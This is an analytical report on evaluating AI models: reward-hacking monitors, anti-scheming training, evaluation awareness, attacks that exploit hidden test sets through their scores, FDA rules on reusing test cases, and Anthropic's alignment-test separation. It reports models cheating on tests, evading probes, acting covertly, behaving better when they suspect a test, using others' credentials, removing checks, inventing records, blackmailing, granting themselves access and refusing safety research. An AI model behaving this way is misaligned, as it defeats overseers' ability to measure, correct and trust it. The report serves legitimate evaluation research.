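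### When a monitor can help in training

Wong and colleagues make the best available case for putting a monitor's verdict into the reward anyway. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on three tasks with known loopholes. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the tests. In the medical task, it could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess at a diagnosis. When writing short biographies, it could raise its score for detail by making up facts. The team repeated each training setup ten times. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the study bears only indirectly on OpenAI's rule.

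One monitor was a larger language model given a general description of reward hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In the coding task, the team set both to flag about 5% of honest answers and subtracted reward from every flagged answer. Most training runs still ended in cheating. The model trained with the language model monitor solved slightly more problems than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than the same model did when trained without the loophole.

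The monitors' accuracy before training did not explain this failure. The team also built artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except for a fixed share of random errors. Artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Training can lead the model towards the kinds of answer that a real monitor tends to misjudge, but random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

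With random mistakes, it is possible to work out when cheating stops paying. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing its tests. A successful cheat earns both, and the paper's figures fit a penalty of 3 for each flag. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns on average

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time, so it earns

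0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns more reward on average. By the same arithmetic, this holds whenever the monitor's accuracy p is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the model's honest success rate. The monitor must be right more than 90% of the time if the model honestly solves 20% of its problems, and a little over 75% of the time if it solves 49%.

Those were the model's starting success rates on the hardest and easiest of the team's three sets of problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where cheating started about 70 training steps later on average. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding in the previous section that exploitation began on problems the model rarely solved. Choosing easier problems may be the simplest way to reduce cheating, but a developer can't do it indefinitely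 without giving up progress on hard ones.

The team also tested whether other judges could detect cheating that the training judge had learned to miss. On the first three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, not used in training, fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. If a developer trains against one judge and uses another for the release decision, the second would therefore miss much of the same cheating, even if the two were developed independently. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too weak or poorly prompted, so stronger ones might do better.

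There was some sign of this. All four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against the best judge, compared with 12.7% after training against the original one.

When the penalty was small or rare, the model cheated anyway. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, but also encouraged the model to change its internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers. An alternative is screening, in which the developer drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this stopped the change in internal activity completely, although the model could still exploit weaknesses the probe had from the start. Screening did not help with model judges.

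The team then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. It made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge and combined the probes with screening.

| Task | Monitor | Cheating with the simple penalty | Cheating after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4% |
| Medical questions | Model judge | Some reduction | −23.2% |
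| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9% |
| Biographies | Model judge | No reduction | −86.2% |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical task, both redesigned monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training, compared with 68% on the data used to build it. Easier problems and screening made the results slightly worse for that probe, so not all the lessons from the coding task carry over.

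The study used one small model and known loopholes, so the team could count the cheating directly. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole can detect the cheating only through the monitor's flags. Wong and colleagues don't claim to have removed the need for well-designed tasks.

### Training on some situations and testing on others

The second OpenAI experiment tested whether a model trained to behave better would also do so in situations it hadn't met in training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Researchers can't observe hidden goals directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

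The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In this case, the principles forbade covert actions. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on one set of situations, then tested them with 26 evaluations that differed from the training material and contained more than 180 environments.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
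|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A roughly thirtyfold reduction in unfamiliar environments is strong evidence that the models had not just memorised the training cases. Holdouts make this kind of evidence possible. The penalty in the March experiment offered nothing comparable, because the encouraging results came from the same monitor used in training. However, the anti-scheming training taught the models how to reason as well as what to do, so a chain of thought that cites the right principles is not independent evidence of good motives.

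Evaluation awareness raises a larger doubt. The models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment, so the researchers could measure this awareness. They also manipulated it to find out whether it affected behaviour. The models took covert actions less often when they reasoned that they were being tested, and more often when they reasoned that they were not. The researchers concluded that awareness could explain part of the improvement, but they couldn't determine how much.

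To set a limit on that share, suppose the training only made o3 recognise tests more often. When o3 did not recognise a test, it would still act covertly at least 13% of the time, because 13% was the original average and recognising tests had only lowered it. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, o3 could have failed to recognise no more than about 3% of the tests (0.4 / 13). Awareness could therefore explain the whole improvement only if the trained model recognised at least about 97% of its tests.

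Smaller amounts of awareness would still distort the result. If a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test, then its rate of covert action in real use is the measured rate divided by the share of tests it failed to recognise.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured rate of covert action | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
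| 60% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 97% | 0.4% | 13% |

At 60% recognition, the training would still have achieved most of its apparent improvement. At 90%, the true rate would be ten times the measured one. Counting the chains of thought that mention a test gives only a minimum for the first column, because models sometimes suspect a test without saying so.

### What newer models do when they suspect a test

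On at least one test, OpenAI's later models did not behave better when they suspected they were being tested, contrary to the assumption behind the table. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, that compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

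The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether they suspected a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). In the second case, they presumably mistook a genuine warning for a planted instruction and thought they should ignore it.

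The test cases were only approximately matched to real sessions, and six models from one company are a small sample. The guesses also weren't assigned at random, so a confusing test case could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. But the study shows that a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that true behaviour is a bit worse than the test result, because here it was better.

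An informal experiment on Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line at the start, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

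peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls the result very tentative. It comes from one environment, and an explicit announcement is a stronger hint than most tests contain. The wider benchmark is perhaps more worrying. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated too, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of its lead on the benchmark comes from recognising tasks designed to catch cheating.

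OpenAI expects the problem to grow. According to Infobae, the company finds that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look fake to the next. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the simulated tools can give inconsistent answers. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show. It treats a test on which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like a contaminated one.

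Under the September guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress when the rate is too high. This is sensible as long as nobody uses the rate as a training signal. A developer who penalised every mention of a test would probably get fewer mentions, but couldn't tell whether the model had stopped suspecting tests or only stopped writing about them. Baker and colleagues had the same problem with cheating.

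### What a holdout proves when the model recognises it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a well-known experiment in which a game-playing program earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It would have passed a proper holdout of a thousand new levels with the coin in the usual place, but one level with the coin somewhere else would have shown that it had learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

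The 180 environments in the anti-scheming study were new to the models, but researchers had built them, like the training situations, to see what a model would do. A good result on them shows that the training works in unfamiliar tests, and it is also evidence about real use if the model can't tell tests from real use. If the model can tell, we would expect the same score whether it behaves well because it wants to or because someone is checking. Adding another thousand environments of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.

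To tell these apart, the developer has to change what the model believes about its situation. Højmark and colleagues instil opposing beliefs in a model to measure whether it is seeking reward. peralice's added sentence is a cruder version of the same idea. A large change in behaviour is a warning sign even if the model scores well in both conditions. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because the model might not have believed what it was told, or might have suspected a test all along.

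Real use is the other source of evidence, and Hsu and Arnesen's comparison depended on it. According to Infobae, OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of models during training and internal use, and with auditing agents that have a large computing budget to search for failures. The fixed tests are still useful for comparing models and spotting regressions. The auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and invented records without telling the user. These findings show that the failures exist, whether or not the models suspected a test, but a search that finds nothing has the same weakness as a clean test result.

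The most useful evidence of this kind for a release decision comes from the developer's own staff using the candidate model for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Internal use produces fewer and less varied cases than public release would, and staff who know the model well may not notice what an ordinary user would. But because most of those cases are ordinary work, a model that behaves differently in tests is less likely to show its test behavior there.

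## Reusing a hidden test set: the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the FDA's rules

Adaptive reuse makes a test less reliable even if the developer hides the items from its engineers, its models and the public, because the scores reveal information about the items.

### What a score gives away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only the scores. If a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, an attacker who knows none of the answers can submit 1,000 sheets of random answers and keep the 500 or so that score above 50%. The attacker then makes a final sheet by choosing the most common answer to each question among the kept sheets. A typical kept sheet is right on only 50.4% of the questions, but the majority vote combines these small advantages, and the final sheet scores about 57%. On new questions it would score 50%. Rounding the scores to the nearest percentage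 point would weaken the attack but not stop it.

An honest team can do something similar by accident if it tries many small changes to the training recipe, keeps the ones that raise the hidden score, and combines them. Some of those changes are real improvements, but others just happened to raise the score on these particular items. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that this can happen to a benchmark a company uses internally to test improvements before deploying them.

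How fast a test loses its value depends on whether earlier answers influence later questions. Here a question is a request for one candidate's pass rate, k is the number of questions and n is the number of hidden items.

| When the developer chooses the questions | Largest error grows like | n = 10,000, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All before seeing any answer | √((ln k) / n) | 0.03 |
| Each after seeing the earlier scores | up to √(k / n) | 0.32 |

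These formulas leave out constants, so they show how errors grow but not how large they are. In the example above, the attack gains about 7 points, while picking the best of the 1,000 random sheets would gain about 1.6. Asking ten times as many questions raises the error by about 15% in the first row and more than triples it in the second.

*The Generic Holdout*, a paper on adaptive data analysis, expresses the same limits as the number of questions that a test set of n examples can support. That number is exponential in n if the questions are fixed in advance, but only proportional to n if the developer reads ordinary scores and adapts later questions to them. More sophisticated methods raise the adaptive limit to about n².

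### Thresholdout

One of those methods is Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) present in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm, which handles each question as follows:

1. It calculates the score on the training data and the score on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
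3. If the gap is smaller, it reports the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from an "overfitting budget".
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a candidate scores 84% on the training data and 82% on the holdout. The developer sees the training score, 84%. If the next candidate scores 91% and 83%, the developer sees a figure near 83% and uses up one unit of the budget.

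The method relies on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much influence on an answer, so the developer can't learn enough about particular items to fit a model to them. Questions that don't reveal overfitting barely reduce the holdout's reliability, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that do reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n².

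Dwork and colleagues tried the method on data in which the attributes had no relation to the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip. Their simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and more strongly than is typical by chance. About 500 attributes would pass this filter by luck. The analyst combined the strongest 500 into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. Its true accuracy was 50%, because the labels were random.

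When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to it, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold of about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. By the paper's formula, a developer who wants to ask 50 questions, with every answer within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence and an overfitting budget of one, would need a holdout of about 1.3 million items. The experiment used far less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. A developer with a few thousand items would have to rely on the experiments because the theorem would not cover a holdout that small.

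Thresholdout also needs adapting to language models, because their training data rarely comes with a score comparable to the holdout's. Dwork and colleagues note that the estimate checked against the holdout can come from anywhere, so a developer could use the score from its own development test. They also offer a one-sided version that reacts only when this estimate is too high, which is the error that matters for a release. A related method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of failures.

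### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get a better guarantee by asking for less. The operator of a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. It scores the new submission on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the best so far by more than a fixed margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
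3. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

This reveals little because the published score can rise only a few times, about 20 at most with a margin of 5 points. A complete record of 1,000 submissions then takes about 360 bits, compared with about 13,000 bits for 1,000 exact scores on 10,000 items. With so little information, a developer can reach only a limited number of different candidates, and the bound for questions fixed in advance applies to all of them together.

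The error then grows at most like the cube root of (ln kn)/n, so it barely depends on the number of submissions. The guarantee is still loose, allowing an error of about 16 points for 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions.

The Ladder did much better than that in experiments. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack badly inflated scores when every score was published to five decimal places, the usual method on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck. Random submissions set new records less and less often (about seven times in 1,000 tries, even without a margin), so the attacker had very few useful submissions to combine.

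They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. Most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the winner, so the Ladder had withheld little useful information.

Both experiments used a version that calculates the margin from how much the new submission's results differ from the current best's. If the two disagree on 10% of 4,000 items, the margin is about half a percentage point. An equally good candidate would clear that by luck about one time in six, which is lenient for a release decision.

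The protection also depends on keeping a single record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company whose teams share a hidden set should therefore keep one record for all of them.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Two heavily reused image benchmarks suggest that the worst case is not typical. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images on which researchers have reported hundreds of results. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes how a team built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by closely following the original procedures. Existing models scored lower on the new images, but the models that had done best on the old tests also did best on the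 new ones, and each point gained on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most time to adapt to the test. The team instead attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

In their 2019 paper *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for the same effect in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. As in ARC Prize's later contest, competitors could check their progress against one hidden set, while a second one, used once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

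Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder.
- *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to how alike the competing models are. Two models that agree on 95% of 10,000 answers differ by luck by only about 0.2 points, compared with nearly 0.6 points for two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time.
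- *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible labels helps. A random guess among a thousand labels is nearly always wrong, so its score reveals little about the right one.

The size of the test set also matters. Even Blum and Hardt's attack, run with 500 scores, would gain only about 2 points on 50,000 yes-or-no items, but it would gain about 24 on 400 items. Many release tests for language models are closer to 400 items, so the experience with ImageNet is only modest reassurance about them.

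### When a model can be best in many ways

Release decisions for language models also use many scores at once, such as coding, reasoning and refusals. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study how this affects the Ladder's protection. With a single ranking, few candidates set a record. If users can weight ten criteria as they like, a candidate that is mediocre on average may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about coding. Far more candidates then set records, and each record gives the developer information about the test set.

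For a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed in the worst case provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 then requires ten times as much data, instead of about 1.7 times as much. Publishing only the winner's name doesn't prevent this square-root growth.

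They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each fake submission was a "router" that sent each prompt to one of two real models according to a random rule. The attacker saw either the task-by-task results of any router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, or only new records in the overall average. The attacker then kept the rules that got good feedback and combined them by majority vote. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

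| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, task-by-task results | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. Releasing feedback only after an improvement of more than half a point cut the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities to 67% when the feedback was task-by-task results and to 8% when it was overall records.

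These were deliberate attacks, and the smallest used 2,048 submissions. A developer that tested one candidate a week for ten years would make 520. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, but their result weakens the argument that developers are safe because they respond only to clear improvements. The theory also suggests restricting the comparisons as a remedy. If the developer can compare candidates on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially. A gate with ten tests and ten fixed thresholds is therefore much easier to protect than a table of scores that staff can weight however they like.

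### The FDA's rules for medical software

Medical regulators face the same problem with test cases that are much harder to replace. Computer-assisted detection software marks suspicious areas on scans, such as possible tumours on a mammogram, for a doctor to check. Companies have to show the US Food and Drug Administration that it works, and each test case is a real patient whose diagnosis someone has to establish. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) sets out what a company should do if it wants to reuse test cases.

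The agency discourages reuse. If a company has retrained its algorithm since the last test, or has a new one, the FDA encourages it to collect new, independent cases. If only something like the style of the on-screen markers has changed, the old cases may be acceptable with new readers (the doctors who interpret the scans in the study). A company that reuses cases anyway should apply these controls:

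| Control | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time | How far earlier results apply to the next test |
| Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods | The gap between the test and current practice |
| Set a small, fixed limit on the uses of each case | How much the company can learn about one case |
| Let only summary results leave the assessment team | What the algorithm's developers learn from each test |
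| Log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the results | Attempts that nobody counts |
| Use new readers in every study | Readers becoming tuned to the cases |

Random draws and the limit on uses reinforce each other. Suppose a company has 5,000 cases, draws 500 for each test and allows three uses per case. It can run at most 30 tests before it needs more cases, and any two tests share about 50 cases on average. If a team had tuned its algorithm to gain 7 points on the first 500 cases, the next test would overstate the algorithm's performance by only about 0.7 points.

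The FDA also asks for an audit trail that includes results the company never reported to the agency, so a reviewer, unlike a visitor to Chatbot Arena, can see how many attempts failed before one passed.

A company that reuses cases should report results separately for the reused and the new ones. A much better result on the reused cases suggests that the software was tuned to them, though this is hard to confirm with small samples. If the software finds 88% of the tumours in 200 reused cases and 80% in 100 new ones, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. The FDA acknowledges that the separate results will be less precise and treats them as a guide to the trend.

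All of this is advice, and the FDA doesn't say how small the "small fixed limit" should be. A summary score can also leak information, as Blum and Hardt's attack shows. The rules combine several partial protections without added noise or specialised mathematics, so an AI company could copy most of them directly.

### Approving one update after another

Software that learns from new data can be updated often, and each update must be approved or rejected. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats these decisions as one multiple-testing problem, where the goal is to limit the chance of ever approving an unacceptable update.

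Suppose a company learns only whether each update passed. The second update it proposes may depend on one earlier result, the third on two, and so on, so over ten rounds there are 1,023 different updates it could end up testing. The simplest way to keep the overall risk of a wrong approval at 5% is to divide the 5% by 1,023. An update must then beat the required standard by 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. On a 400-item test with a standard error of 2 points, that is nearly 8 points instead of about 3. The 2022 paper develops less demanding procedures for small test sets, and assumes that developers don't deliberately use earlier results to overfit.

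Quality can gradually decline even under strict tests if each update only has to match the one before it. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". Suppose a gate approves any candidate that scores no more than 2 points below the current version on 1,600 items. A candidate that is really 1 point worse will pass about three times in four. If the developer proposes such a candidate every month, the product will be about 9 points worse after a year.

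Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that put no limit on the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies that limited wrong approvals controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such guarantees assume the data come from the same source throughout. But a hospital's equipment and patients change over time, as do the questions people ask a chatbot.

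### A budget for weekly candidates

Suppose a developer produces a new candidate model every week and releases one every quarter. It wants released models to pass at least 80% of tasks of a certain kind, and it has 4,400 hidden test items. It could set aside 2,000 for weekly checks and divide the other 2,400 into six sealed sets of 400.

The weekly checks are the ones at risk from reuse. The Ladder's counting argument gives a ceiling on the damage. If N is the number of different candidates that the developer might end up testing, then with 95% confidence no hidden score is further from the truth than

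√(ln(2N / 0.05) / 2n)

With n = 2,000 and 52 candidates a year, the ceiling depends heavily on what the developer learns each week:

| Weekly feedback | N | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end of the year | 52 | 4.4 points |
| An alarm if something is wrong, with checks ending at the fifth alarm | 2.9 million | 6.8 points |
| Pass or fail | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10 points |
| The exact score | about 10¹⁶⁸ | 31 points |

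Real errors would probably be much smaller. Blum and Hardt's attack, using 52 exact scores, would gain about 3.6 points on a yes-or-no test of this size. But the developer loses little by using the alarm, so there is not much reason to publish exact scores. The alarm also works well with more frequent testing, because checking a candidate every day instead of every week raises the ceiling only from 6.8 points to 8.4.

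The alarm could work like the one-sided version of Thresholdout. Engineers test each candidate as often as they like on a development set of 2,000 items that they can read. Someone outside the team runs the candidate on the 2,000 hidden items and raises an alarm if the development score is more than 4 points higher than the hidden score. If the two scores differ only by luck, the chance of a false alarm over a year is about 4%. After the fifth alarm, the developer replaces the hidden items and moves the old ones into the development set.

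The weekly check shows whether the development score can still be trusted, but it is too imprecise to decide a release. For that, the developer tests one candidate on a sealed set of 400 items and then retires the set. Six sets are enough for four releases and two second attempts. If a release can have two attempts, the pass mark for each should be about 84% instead of 83%. This keeps the total chance of releasing a model whose true pass rate is only 80% at about 5%. A candidate with a true pass rate of 86% would still pass a given attempt nearly nine times in ten. If both attempts fail, the developer should wait until the next quarter, because a third attempt would weaken the test further.

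Scores from different sealed sets aren't directly comparable, since one set may be harder than another, as the new ImageNet images were. The developer should therefore also run the model it offered at the start of the year on each sealed set. If the candidate scores clearly below that model, the developer should stop the release even if the candidate is about as good as last quarter's version, because that version may also have been worse than the start-of-year model.

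## Anthropic's separation of alignment tests from training

Alignment tests are harder to hold out from training than coding tests. A developer can set aside a few hundred coding problems and score a model on them once, but much of the evidence about alignment comes from researchers who probe a model, follow up anything odd and then want to fix what they find. In 2025, critics attacked Anthropic's approach to this problem, and in 2026 the company published a more formal scheme.

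### The dispute over Claude 4

Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models described running the same alignment evaluations on many snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. A pseudonymous critic on a forum for AI safety researchers took this to mean that Anthropic used the results to steer the next stage of training and would continue until the model passed enough of the tests. Such a procedure would stop only when a model passed, so passing would be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

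The critic described two kinds of bad model that would pass the tests. The first has learned to behave well in the particular cases the tests cover but still misbehaves in similar ones. It may never have trained on the tests, and may just be the first snapshot that happened to pass. The second knows when it is being tested and behaves well so that it will be released. The critic doubted that Claude Opus 4 was the second kind, but thought that a company that had built such a model by mistake would have published much the same system card.

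Two of the card's co-authors replied. One said that the team hadn't pushed very hard against the alignment assessment for this release, and that the critic's description applied only to ordinary behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. For other behaviours, the researchers kept inventing new ways to provoke the model. This co-author accepted that training until nobody could provoke bad behaviour would eventually have the same effect, only later than with a fixed set of tests.

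The other co-author said the team's actual stopping rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, the team gave more weight to another. But this co-author admitted that the team had not strictly separated training from test or deliberately ignored any evaluation until the end.

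The same co-author thought a hidden schemer was unlikely because the team had also tested earlier snapshots and earlier models. A deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This is a fair argument against a hidden schemer, but it doesn't apply to a brittle model, which would fail openly in early snapshots and start to pass once training had covered the cases it had failed.

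Both co-authors said they had never offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe. One argued that releasing Claude Opus 4 was justified because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That argument won't apply to future models, and the same co-author agreed that the methods would miss problems in a model capable of hiding its aims.

### Three sets of data

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to a small group of outside customers. It warns that an evaluation can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. This can happen when developers frequently adjust the model against the evaluation, especially if they have many ways to adjust it. It can also happen when they supervise the chain of thought, even if the training tasks look nothing like the evaluation.

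The company compares its way of fixing faults to the three-way split used in machine learning:

| Set | What it consists of | What Anthropic does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Monitoring during training, audits of the model, and monitoring of real use | Looks for problems, but doesn't train or tune against it while developing a fix |
| Validation | A simple, fixed evaluation that recreates a problem found in the test layer | Tries out possible fixes |
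| Training | Data from a third, separate distribution | Changes the model |

Suppose an audit finds that a model deletes other people's files when asked to tidy a shared folder. The team writes 100 short scenarios designed to elicit this behavior and uses them as the validation set. It then writes training data on something related but different, such as checking with people before cancelling their bookings. It trains several versions, keeps the one that does best on the validation set, and runs a new audit.

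The fix has to work in both the 100 scenarios and the audit. A model that has only learned to be careful with bookings will fail the scenarios. If the team tried so many versions that the one it chose merely suits those scenarios, the audit should reveal that.

Audits suit this role because they have no fixed list of questions that a model could memorise. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, explains that each run generates several new prompts and that testers can adapt their prompts to surprising behaviour. Anthropic also uses fixed public datasets, and for these it relies on canary strings, distinctive markers placed in test files so that developers can find and remove copies from their training data. It also says that it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training.

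The test layer is less separate from training than the table suggests. Anthropic keeps it out of the work on each fix, but test results can still influence later attempts. If the fresh audit finds that the model still deletes files, the team will try again using what it learned from the audit, which is a slow form of adaptive reuse. An audit also gives engineers more information than the alarm in the previous section's weekly budget, because they can read transcripts instead of getting one bit at a time. Anthropic doesn't report how many rounds a typical fix takes.

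Anthropic also uses the same monitoring tools to filter the transcripts that a model learns to imitate, though it doesn't use the monitors' verdicts as rewards. A filter puts less pressure on a model than a penalty does, since it only removes examples. Still, a fault that the monitors miss will pass through the filter into training and then go unnoticed in the test layer as well.

### Four faults

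Anthropic uses the full, slow procedure only for subtler faults, where it wants to understand the cause before changing anything. If a model refuses too many or too few requests, the company adds examples of the right behaviour. If a model exploits a flawed grader, the company repairs the grader or the training task.

One of these was a tendency to refuse to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets on safe behaviour by agents, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain features of style. The team showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the balance without adding any data about safety research. A lower refusal rate on the test afterwards is therefore good evidence that the cause is gone, whereas training on helpful answers to requests for help with safety research would have lowered the rate whether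 or not the cause remained.

The second fault was blackmail by models acting as agents. Anthropic believes that it came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that later training hadn't suppressed it enough. The fix took several months and used new data very unlike the blackmail evaluation. Training on a few hundred examples of a model declining to blackmail someone would have been much quicker and would probably have produced the same score on that evaluation.

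The third fault appeared when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. The model sometimes gave itself access that nobody had granted, destroyed things while cleaning up or working around an obstacle, or did more than the task required. Anthropic built new reinforcement learning environments that tempt a model to do these things and penalise it when it does. In some, the transcript starts after the misbehaviour, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

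To avoid overfitting, Anthropic didn't check the environments against any evaluation while building them, and it deliberately made them different from its evaluations. It also didn't copy the situations in which staff had seen the problems. The environments reward a model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task. A reward for finishing would give the model a reason to misbehave and conceal it, which is roughly what happened in OpenAI's experiment with a penalty for bad intent.

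The most worrying behaviour had appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, and the evaluation suite hadn't produced it. Prepared tests had also missed behaviour that OpenAI's long-horizon model showed during ordinary work. Anthropic admits it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally.

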